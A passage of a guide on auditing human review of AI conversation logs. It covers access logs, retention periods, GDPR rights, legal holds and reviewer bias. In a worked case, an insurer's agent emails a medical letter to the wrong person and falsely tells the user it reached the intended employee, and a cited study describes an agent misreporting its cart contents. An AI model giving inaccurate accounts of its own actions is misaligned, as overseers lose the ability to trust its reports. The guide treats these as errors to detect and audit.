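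Entries in the feed can arrive two business days after the event, so a customer can't use them to stop someone who is reading a record. The customer also has to save the message identifiers in its own log, or it will know that someone opened a message but not which one. The feed doesn't cover consumer plans, Claude for Enterprise, or Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

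Customers can test part of this themselves with a beta feature. Logs of this type give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. Software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. The company signs that final fingerprint. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 1,000 entries takes about ten other fingerprints. Customers can also check that today's log still contains everything in last month's, provided they saved last month's signed fingerprint.

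These proofs can show that nobody has changed or removed an entry since Anthropic recorded it, but not that every view produced an entry, which depends on Anthropic having connected all the tools that can reach the content. Even if the log is intact, a customer still has to read the entries to look for wrongdoing. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide from an open-source project, separates checks on whether the log's operator is behaving correctly from checks on whether the entries reveal wrongdoing, and warns that people often complete some of the checks and assume they have done them all.

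Anthropic calls the internal log of its reviewers' access "tamper-proof", while the customer feed is described on the product page as "tamper-evident". The second is a weaker claim, because it means only that changes would be detectable.

Neither company's page cites an independent test of the other promises, such as that managers consider requests carefully or that reviewers can't suppress an entry. Outside auditors do examine both companies' access controls for general security certificates such as ISO 27001. A certificate is some evidence that the controls exist, but it doesn't show how often a safety reviewer has opened a record without a good reason.

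### Who audits the access log

In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her patient file. The hospital's access log showed only the five most recent consultations of the file, identified the department instead of the person, and was erased when the file went back to the archive. She couldn't prove who had read her file, and she lost in the Finnish courts. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her private life.

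The insurer's log should record every access and the name of the person who made it. Anthropic's feed identifies only the department, so a customer can't tell whether forty views came from forty employees or from one. Anthropic has to check for repeated views by one employee itself.

Someone outside the review team, such as the data protection officer or an internal auditor, should audit the log. The manager who approves requests is a poor choice because the audit should also look for careless approvals. A customer that receives a feed from its provider should audit that feed too, by comparing its entries with any alerts or incidents the customer already knows about.

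Some problems are visible without opening a single conversation:

- Someone viewed a record that belongs to no case, or to a case that closed weeks ago.
- A reviewer opens full excerpts far more often than colleagues with similar work.
- A reviewer opened a record about their own manager or someone in their own team.
- A manager approves requests within seconds and has never refused one.
- An administrator opened a record directly, or the numbering of the entries has a gap.

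Software should check every entry for these signs, because a random sample will probably miss a single act of snooping. Suppose reviewers open 600 records in a month and the auditor examines 60 at random. Even if all 60 were justified, the 95% upper bound on unjustified access is about 5% of the month's total, or 30 records. If one reviewer looked up one colleague, the sample had a 10% chance of including that record. The insurer can also plant a fake record with a tempting title and no case number, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

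The access log itself contains personal data. *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?* (Huynh, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that records which outside services receive data from a voice assistant, so that users can ask it where their data went. The paper says such a log needs its own access controls, and suggests making it less precise, for example by rounding times to the nearest half-hour. Rounding would be a mistake in the insurer's access log, where ten minutes may separate an approved view from an unapproved one. The insurer can better limit the risk by leaving out the content of the conversation and the names of the people in it.

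### Reviewers who saw too much

In August 2025, four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider that they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. One, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, saw personal data in more than half of them (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*). Users had typed some of these details, and Meta had placed others alongside the chat histories.

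In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see, but lets them access certain personal information on projects about personalisation. The contractors thought unredacted data was more common in Meta's projects than in those of other clients, though this is the impression of a few people.

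The contractors had permission to see everything they saw, so a better access log would have made little difference. The most useful control would have been to leave out the details that Meta added. Meta knew exactly which details those were, so it would not have needed a detector to find them. Masking would have removed some of what users typed.

OpenAI faced similar criticism in September 2026, when 404 Media reported on an internal programme, Project Lily. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). They don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of ChatGPT's stored memory about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses and roughly where the person lives. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that some users had asked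 ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential.

OpenAI runs the conversations through its Privacy Filter first, but it concedes that the filter can miss uncommon identifying details, especially in short chats. The memory summary makes this worse by adding facts from other conversations. A contractor may need part of the summary to judge a personalised answer, but OpenAI could show only the memories that the model used.

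Real conversations also reached journalists. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that 404 Media obtained some, along with instruction guides and information from Slack channels. How the text left the review system isn't public, so it is hard to know whether a block on copying would have stopped it. In a similar case in 2019, a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than 1,000 recordings from Google's voice assistant.

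Perfect copying controls would have prevented the leak, and without it many users might never have learned that people could read their chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users this, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after publication. An organisation that blocks copying should give reviewers a protected way to report a bad practice to the data protection officer or a regulator without taking any conversations with them.

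In early 2026, contractors in Kenya told Swedish newspapers that they had watched footage from Meta's smart glasses of people undressing and using the toilet. Fortune (2026) reports that the footage came from users who had opted to share data for AI training, but the people they filmed had not agreed to this. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that Meta ended its contract with Sama, the contractors' employer, and that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Software that removed footage of naked people before anyone watched it would have protected the people filmed better than rules about who could watch.

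All these contractors were reviewing material to improve a product, and according to Tom's Hardware, Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's manual safety checks. Safety reviewers may work under much stricter controls, so these cases are weak evidence that they leak conversations. The cases are stronger evidence that access controls do little once a company has decided to show hundreds of people more than they need to see.

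### How long the companies keep records

Stored records can leak, and courts can demand them, so the retention period matters even if nobody opens them. Anthropic lists its periods for business customers in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and for individuals in *How long do you store my data?*. The table compares these periods with those of the other providers.

| Service | What the company keeps | Period | Date of the information |
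|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Prompts that its classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, the most capable outside models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Google's Gemini API and AI Studio | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days | February 2026 |
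| Microsoft Foundry | Prompts and answers stored for human review | No period stated | October 2025 |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, standard API | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Undated |
| Anthropic, consumer chats that the user deletes | The deleted conversation | Up to 30 days after deletion | Undated |
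| Anthropic, conversations flagged as violations | Inputs and outputs | Up to two years | Undated |
| Anthropic, conversations flagged as violations | Classification scores | Up to seven years | Undated |

Microsoft's earlier documentation gave a 30-day limit, but a customer should get that figure in writing before relying on it. A dispute over whether Anthropic needs even 30 days of logs from its business customers led it to let them store the data themselves.

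A longer retention period can be less intrusive if it applies to fewer records. The insurer has a million conversations a month, so keeping all of them for 55 days means storing about 1.8 million at any time. If it kept only the 5,090 that its detector flags each month, and kept those for 90 days, it would store about 15,000.

For the same reason, a two-year period for flagged content is safe only if the flags are fairly accurate. If the insurer kept every flagged record for two years, it would eventually hold about 122,000 conversations, about 120,000 of them harmless. The insurer should return a record to its ordinary deletion date once a reviewer finds that the flag was wrong. Anthropic doesn't promise to do this on either of its two pages.

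#### Keeping scores longer than content

Anthropic doesn't explain why it keeps scores for five years longer than the content they describe. A score reveals much less than a conversation, so keeping it longer is easier to justify. Old scores could help the company recognise someone who returns after a ban, or show whether a classifier has become stricter over time. They could also be evidence in a lawsuit. Most contract claims in England expire after six years, so a company that wants evidence for that whole period plus a margin might well keep scores for seven.

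These reasons are weaker when the score stays attached to a person. Once Anthropic deletes the content, nobody can check whether the score was right. A user who learns in the fourth year that a classifier linked them to child abuse no longer has the conversation to disprove it. The score may also come from a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced because it made too many mistakes.

The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. An organisation can measure a classifier over time using totals without names, but to recognise a banned user it needs a record of the ban and the reason for it. It therefore makes sense to keep identifiable scores for a long time only if a person confirmed the violation, and to turn the rest into statistics when the organisation deletes the content.

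### When the law requires an organisation to keep records

The EU's AI Act will require some logs to be kept for longer than 30 days. Companies that develop high-risk systems (Article 19) and organisations that use them (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions, including insurers, keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

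Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They probably won't cover the insurer's email agent.

The six-month minimum may not apply to the full text of every conversation. Under Article 12, the purpose of the logs is to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, and for most systems the article doesn't list what they must contain. Data protection law also takes precedence over both retention articles. An insurer with a high-risk agent could reasonably keep the times, tool calls and errors for six months and delete pasted documents sooner, though no court has confirmed this interpretation.

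A legal hold is a duty, arising from a court case or an investigation, to keep records that the organisation would otherwise delete. If the colleague seeks compensation for the leaked letter, the insurer must suspend deletion of the records relevant to the claim. It should not suspend deletion of the other 999,999 conversations, and only staff with a role in the claim should have access to the held records.

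#### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The best-known legal hold on AI conversations came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had trained models on its articles and that the models could reproduce them. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and feared that people who used the chatbot to get around paywalls were the most likely to delete their chats.

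On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order overrode users' deletions as well as OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule. It covered ChatGPT's consumer plans and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

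OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and the court recorded this in a 9 October order. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so all predated the preservation order. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and handing over only the relevant conversations. It argued that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did.

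Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He rejected the argument that the court had to choose the least intrusive option, a position close to the opposite of the GDPR's necessity test. The court relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that restricts who can see the conversations. Those safeguards are valuable, but if de-identification failed in just one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 of the 20 million conversations would still identify someone.

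The case shows that a court order can override a provider's promise to delete logs on schedule, whatever the contract says. The hold did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A European company also can't assume that an American order makes it lawful to keep the logs, since the GDPR's legal obligation ground requires a duty under EU or member state law.

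### Requests for access and erasure

Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their data (Article 15) and, in certain circumstances, for its erasure (Article 17). The organisation normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. Both the user and the colleague have these rights over flagged records.

An access request covers the user's personal data in the review records as well as the conversation. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A reviewer's comment that a user "seems to be lying" is very probably the user's personal data too, as is a misuse score. Reviewers should therefore write notes they would be comfortable letting the user read.

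In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the same court held that people can learn when and why employees consulted their data. They normally can't learn the employees' names unless they need the names to exercise their rights. The insurer can therefore give the colleague the date and purpose of each access recorded in its log.

The copy mustn't harm other people's rights. The insurer should give the colleague her letter and the details of where it went, but remove the user's unrelated questions. The insurer can also withhold the exact rule that triggered a flag if revealing it would help people avoid detection, but it can't refuse the whole request for that reason.

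The right to erasure in Article 17 doesn't apply where the organisation needs the data for a legal claim or to comply with a legal obligation, so a user who leaked the letter on purpose can't have the evidence erased. Those exceptions don't cover a record that a reviewer has already cleared. If the insurer relies on legitimate interests and the user objects, the insurer needs a compelling reason to keep the record, and a mistaken flag isn't one.

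Users may not realise that a flagged conversation can be kept after they delete it. Anthropic can keep a deleted chat for up to two years if its software has flagged the chat as a violation. Tom's Hardware points out that a ChatGPT conversation may also have entered a separate dataset before the user deletes it.

If the colleague asks the insurer to erase the letter while she is considering a claim, she may lose her best evidence. Article 18 offers an alternative called restriction, under which the insurer stores the data but does almost nothing else with it. The insurer should explain this choice to her before it deletes anything.

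### Deleting notes and copies

Reviewing a record creates copies of its text, which may end up in the case file, an email asking for advice, a test set for the detector and an auditor's folder. A reviewer who pastes the text into an AI tool also creates a copy in another log. Deleting the original does not delete these copies, so the case file should list each one and who holds it.

The periods in this table are suggestions for the insurer, which has to adjust them to national law and any legal hold.

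| Record | When to delete it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a record with a wrong flag | After the next outside audit of dismissed flags | Case number, type of flag and outcome |
| Copy of a randomly sampled conversation | Once reviewers have agreed on the result | The result and the record's chance of selection |
| Copy of a confirmed case | When any dispute, or the time limit for starting one, has ended | A short finding without names |
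| Reviewer's notes | With the copy they describe | Facts that the finding needs |
| Access log entry | Two years after the access | Monthly totals |

Deleting wrongly flagged records immediately would benefit users, but the auditor needs records to judge again. Frequent audits allow the records to be deleted sooner. With an audit every three months, the insurer would hold a dismissed record for three months at most.

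An organisation should keep access log entries longer than the conversations themselves, since people often discover snooping long after it happened. It often can't remove a single conversation from a backup, so it should set a fixed date for the backup to expire and delete the conversation again if it restores the data.

Finding every copy of the medical letter will take some effort. The log may contain it many times, since each later call repeats the chat history. There is another copy in the sent-mail folder, and the stranger who received the letter also has one. When the insurer no longer needs the letter as evidence, it should delete all the copies it controls and keep the stranger's written confirmation that theirs is gone.

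## Reading a case and reaching a finding

The reviewer now has a redacted excerpt of the conversation with the medical letter. They aim to reach a finding that a colleague could check from the same few lines of the log.

### From a question to a finding

The reviewer starts by writing down a specific question. With a question such as "Who chose the address?", the reviewer knows which lines matter and when to stop. "Is this suspicious?" is too broad, because almost any conversation looks a little suspicious to someone searching for misconduct. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also begins with the purpose of the analysis. The paper is for researchers who study how models behave, but much of its advice suits an audit.

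The reviewer then reads the least context that could answer the question. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more helpful than a whole transcript. A narrow window can leave out an instruction the user gave forty messages earlier, so the reviewer should widen it if the question is still open, and note why.

Before deciding, the reviewer lists innocent explanations and looks for evidence of each. If a threat is part of a novel, the conversation usually also contains characters and a plot. Security research should have an authorisation that someone outside the conversation can confirm, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. A tool fault often leaves error messages or repeated calls. In the insurer's case, the user may have mistyped the address, the company may have approved the address without updating its list, or a tool may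 have returned the wrong one.

The reviewer should write down the evidence first, with line numbers, then the finding, then their confidence in it. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking a model for its explanation before its grade, and making it cite the relevant lines, because models sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript. People can make the same mistake, especially if they reach a verdict first and then look for support.

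Each claim needs its own level of confidence. The reviewer may be almost certain that the email left the company but have no idea why the model chose the address. "Can't tell" has to be an allowed finding, because a reviewer who must choose between "misuse" and "harmless" will sometimes guess.

### What the agent said and what it did

An agent's description of its own work can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to order a pizza through an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added two side dishes, and the agent logged three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

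Suppose the insurer's agent told the user that it had sent the letter to Peter Lang in occupational health. The tool records show that the agent's search of the staff directory timed out. The agent then searched the customer contacts, found a policyholder called P. Lang and emailed the letter to that person. The agent's message was false, but that doesn't show that it intended to deceive, since the model may have mistaken the policyholder for the employee. The reviewer should write "the agent's message was wrong" and not "the agent lied".

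Tool records have limits too. If an email tool returns "sent", it may only have accepted the message, so the reviewer should check delivery in the mail server's log. Labels that a language model adds afterwards are even weaker evidence. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for examining agent logs, separates these labels from information extracted directly from the log, such as tool activity and human approvals, and a reviewer's screen should do the same.

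People often check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a visible check failed, but they often missed the problem and remained highly confident when the defective code passed the checks. Some ran generic checks that gave no evidence about the defect.

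A useful check would give a different result if the agent had made a mistake. For example, comparing an email's address with the staff directory helps establish whether the agent sent it to the right person, but confirming that the email was delivered doesn't.

### Written criteria

Reviewers who read the same log lines will disagree if they have different ideas of what an agent may do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) defines a boundary violation as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. That is a good starting point, but a log rarely shows what a user understood, so the insurer's criteria should depend on what the user wrote and what the company allows.

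*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 to grade agent transcripts for flaws in the tests the agents were taking. The insurer could adapt that scale for the emails its agent sends.

| Score | Meaning | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence | The email went to the person the user asked for, and company rules allow it |
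| 1 | Possible | The log doesn't show who chose the recipient, or the request was ambiguous |
| 2 | Clear | The agent chose a recipient nobody asked for, but no sensitive data reached them |
| 3 | Serious | The agent chose a recipient nobody asked for, and sensitive data reached them |

The medical letter scores 3. A user who deliberately asks for a forbidden recipient needs a separate criterion for misuse.

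Criteria work better with examples on both sides of each line. Cases close to the line are the most useful because they cause most of the difficulty. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's experts examine apparent false positives, they typically find borderline material. Dubois and colleagues suggest including an "other" category, which can reveal unexpected cases.

### Double reading and Cohen's kappa

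In double reading, two people judge the same record without seeing each other's findings. The second reading exposes a private conversation to one more person, so the insurer should reserve it for severe cases, ambiguous cases and cases in which someone could lose an account or a job, plus a small sample of the rest.

Suppose reviewers A and B both read 200 flagged records.

| | B: violation | B: harmless | Total |
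|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 records, or 85%. But two people who assigned labels at random would also agree sometimes. A finds a violation in 25% of records and B in 20%, so by chance they would both say "violation" in 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and both say "harmless" in 60% (0.75 × 0.80). The expected chance agreement is 65%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 35 percentage points they achieved:

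κ = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 200 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.71.

Of the 60 records that at least one reviewer considered a violation, both reviewers agreed on only 30. If a user's account depended on one of the other 30, the outcome could depend on which reviewer read it. Reviewer A found more violations than reviewer B, which may mean that A is stricter, although chance alone would split the 30 disagreements at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

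Kappa doesn't show who is right. If both reviewers mistake a joke for a threat, their agreement goes up. Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If the reviewers had agreed on 3 violations and 167 harmless records, with the same 30 disagreements, they would still agree on 85% of records, but kappa would be about 0.09. The insurer therefore shouldn't compare kappas from queues with very different shares of violations.

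A grader can have a high kappa and still miss many cases. Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for tests with unclear answer formats. Its scores had a weighted kappa of 0.74 with the human grades, yet it caught only about 25% of the clear violations. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores, such as a 1 where people gave a 2.

#### Settling disagreements

The system in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) brings in a person when a model is unsure about a video. If the person and the model disagree, another person labels the video and the system uses the majority label. The system doesn't use a second model because that model would often repeat the first one's label.

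A majority vote is quick, but it doesn't explain the result. At the insurer, an adjudicator should read both reviewers' notes, look at the disputed lines and write down which criterion decides the case. If the same dispute keeps recurring, someone needs to rewrite the criterion. Mohl's graders discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus. This can also work if everyone records a judgement first, but otherwise the most senior person may decide the outcome.

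Adding reviewers doesn't correct a bias that the reviewers share. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares groups of reviewers who decide which toxic content to remove. When one reviewer decided, a group matched to Reddit's users reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 4.5 percentage points less than a nationally representative group did. When a majority of five reviewers decided, the gap was 5.0 points.

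### How accurate are people and models?

In a study close to log review, Mohl and colleagues compared language models with five people who read agent transcripts. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases where an agent could pass a test by guessing, and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. It caught 74% of the cases with broken tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. The models sometimes lacked context that the people had, such as the fact that a test had left out software packages on purpose.

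Newer models may do better. The human grades are also an imperfect standard, since the graders could see the models' results and may have missed violations themselves. But the models found some problems that the reviewers would have struggled to find alone.

In content moderation, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional reviewers were more accurate overall than models at spotting material that advertisers want to avoid, although Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded the reviewers' recall in two categories. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. These results support using models to find possible cases and people to judge them.

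Sending uncertain cases to reviewers works best if the model is least confident where it is most often wrong. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that this reduced errors faster for models whose confidence predicted their mistakes well. The insurer can test its model by checking whether reviewers overrule it more often when its confidence is low.

Moderation that combines people and software still leaves errors. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses this combination. They judged 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, and 2.7% of a random sample.

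### How a machine's verdict changes a person's

People tend to accept a label they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label themes in recorded conversations. Without suggestions, the labels chosen by a majority of the five workers on each passage included only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, even when they were told the labels came from AI. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made the workers more confident.

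The themes were open to interpretation, so accepting a label wasn't necessarily a mistake. But two reviewers who have both seen the software's score will agree more often because of it, which inflates their kappa.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for each suggestion they rejected. People sceptical of AI caught more mistakes, while bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. If the insurer's reviewers can accept a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, some will accept flags they doubt. Accepting a flag and rejecting it should therefore take the same amount of work.

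The type of help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found in ten fact-checking experiments that people did not over-rely on the model when shown search results and selected evidence, but did when also shown its verdict and confidence score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not rise significantly when it was wrong.

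A summary can mislead even if it gives no verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise an agent's work, and participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A later design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. Each study had only 12 participants, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

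Trained staff may resist these effects better than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance on automated advice and four that didn't. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. The insurer's reviewers are more like those experts, unless a long queue gives them the same incentive to hurry that workers paid by the task have.

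### Hiding scores, planting cases and rotating reviewers

The simplest remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a finding. The reviewer can then see the score and change the finding, giving a reason. Two people in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) took about 50% longer to label short texts without a model's suggestions, and agreement fell only slightly. At that rate, reading the insurer's 335 monthly flags would take 42 hours instead of 28. Schroeder's workers saved no time with suggestions, so the increase could be much smaller.

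A reviewer who can't see the score still knows that software flagged the record. The reviewer also needs to know where to look, so the screen should highlight the relevant lines without showing the verdict.

Planting known cases addresses a different problem, which is that people miss things they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people looking for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven people appeared to do slightly worse, since voting helps only when each person is right more often than wrong.

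In one field experiment, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also saw images with known answers and learned the right answer after each one. When 20% of these known images also showed cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When half of the known images did, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

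Cell images are very different from conversations, but about a quarter of the insurer's flags are real after automated review, which is close to the share in this experiment. Planted cases should help even more in random samples of unflagged conversations, where reviewers may see no violation for weeks. The insurer should invent these cases so that it doesn't use anyone's real conversation as a training exercise.

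Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. Averaging nine people's answers and correcting them against the known images cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Having nine strangers read a private conversation would be hard to justify, but the insurer can compare each reviewer's stated confidence with their results on planted cases.

The case for rotating reviewers is weaker. Rotation stops one person's habits from deciding every flag of a particular type, and makes it harder for a reviewer to protect a friend. But it doesn't remove biases that the whole team shares, and new reviewers lack the experience that helps them recognise an innocent explanation. The insurer should first hide scores and plant cases, then rotate staff gradually so that someone experienced always remains.

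### Protecting the reviewers

Social media moderators who view violent and abusive material have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, 2026). *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical case. Such reports show that the work can cause harm, but they don't show how often it does.

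There is more research on police and social workers than on content moderators. It shows that exposure to other people's suffering can lead to secondary trauma, depression and anxiety, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift. The insurer's reviewers read far fewer records, but a provider's child safety staff may work in conditions much closer to a moderator's.

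The surest way to protect reviewers is to reduce the amount of disturbing material they see. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-identical items and finding the relevant part of a video so that reviewers don't have to watch all of it. Opening a chat in stages also helps, because a reviewer who can decide the case from the request doesn't read the rest. A short warning such as "describes self-harm" lets the reviewer prepare without revealing whether the software classified the chat as a violation.

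Companies may also offer counselling and group therapy, but it is harder to tell how much these help. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators' self-reports over 18 months of a support programme. Such results can look too good if the people who struggle most leave. *When Testing AI Tests Us* considers how people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour could use moderators' coping strategies, such as staying emotionally distant at work while still reacting normally outside it.

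Rotation may do more for reviewers' wellbeing than for accuracy, because it stops one specialist from reading every severe case. It also gives more people access to sensitive records, so the group sharing this work should be small. Its members should be able to hand over a case without giving a reason.

### What happens after the finding

Reviewers will close most flagged cases. "Harmless" and "not enough evidence" should be separate reasons for closing a case, because if many cases are closed for lack of evidence, the log may be leaving out something important.

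If the software was wrong, the insurer may need to correct the detector, though a single mistake is a poor reason to change it. Correcting the definition is often better than raising the threshold. In the hate speech study, offensive tweets that didn't target a protected group made up an average of 38% of the highest-scoring tweets, so a detector needs to distinguish insults from hate speech. The insurer should test any change on known violations before using it.

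Restricting an account makes sense when a person has misused the system and might do so again. The restriction should match the risk, so an employee who sends confidential files outside the company could lose access to only the agent's email tool. If a criminal used stolen credentials, the insurer should replace the credentials and not punish their owner.

When the system itself is at fault, the insurer has to repair or withdraw it. Here the insurer can switch off email to outside addresses immediately, then make the agent stop and ask when a directory search fails. The developers should recreate the timeout in a test copy to confirm that the agent stops. If they can't fix the problem reliably, email to outside addresses should stay off. Withdrawing the whole agent would be excessive if the fault affects only one tool.

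#### Notice and appeal

Someone who loses access needs to know what the organisation decided and why. The notice should describe the conduct and its date, name the rule, explain the restriction and how long it lasts, and say how to appeal. If it says only "You violated our policies", an innocent person has nothing specific to dispute. In an emergency, the organisation can restrict the account first and send the notice straight afterwards.

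An employee accused of misusing the insurer's AI agent should have a chance to explain before any lasting penalty, whether or not Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Microsoft's business customers usually get that chance.

The new reviewer who handles an appeal should start with the user's explanation and the evidence, and read the original finding only after forming a view. If the appeal succeeds, the insurer should lift the restriction, correct the case file and tell anyone who received the wrong finding. It should also look for other cases that depended on the same mistake.

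### The insurer's case note

The note for the medical letter could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 2026-118, criteria version 3 |
| Question | Who chose the address to which the agent sent a document? |
| Reason for review | The agent sent health data to an unapproved outside address |
| Material read | The user's request, the agent's steps and reply, and the mail server entry. The reviewer did not open the document |
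| Explanations considered | User error, an outdated list of approved addresses, instructions hidden in the document, a tool fault |
| Evidence | The request named an employee but gave no address (line 12). The staff directory timed out (line 15). A customer search returned a person with a similar name (line 17). The agent used that person's address (line 19) and told the user that the employee had received the document (line 21). The mail server confirms delivery. A software search found the address nowhere before line 17, including in the document. The address list was up to date |
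| Finding | Agent error, score 3. A tool fault contributed. No evidence that the user chose the address |
| Confidence | Delivery: almost certain. Source of the address: high |
| Not established | Why the agent treated the customer as the employee. Whether the user was entitled to share the document |
| Second reader | Agreed, after an independent reading |
| Action | Switch off outside email. Ask the recipient to delete the document. Repair and test the directory step |
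| Notice | Tell the user about the error and that the insurer has imposed no restriction. The data protection officer contacts the person the document concerns |
| Outside reporting | The data protection officer decides and keeps a separate record |

The note leaves out the names, the diagnosis and the email address, because nobody needs them to understand the finding. It also uses "an employee" instead of naming the occupational health department, which at a small company might have only one member of staff. The case number still links the note to the people involved, so the insurer must protect the note as personal data.

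## Reporting a finding outside the organisation

The insurer has found that its agent mistakenly sent a colleague's medical letter to a customer. Its data protection officer must now decide whom to tell outside the company. The law requires some reports and sets deadlines for them. It allows but does not require others, such as a warning to the police that a user may hurt someone, so the organisation has to judge whether the danger justifies disclosing a private conversation.

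| Report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What to include | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material (US) | The provider actually knows of an apparent offence | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | Account details and the material itself, at the provider's discretion | Yes |
| Data breach, GDPR Article 33 | Any personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection regulator | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware, where feasible | What happened, how many people and records, likely consequences, remedies, a contact | Yes |
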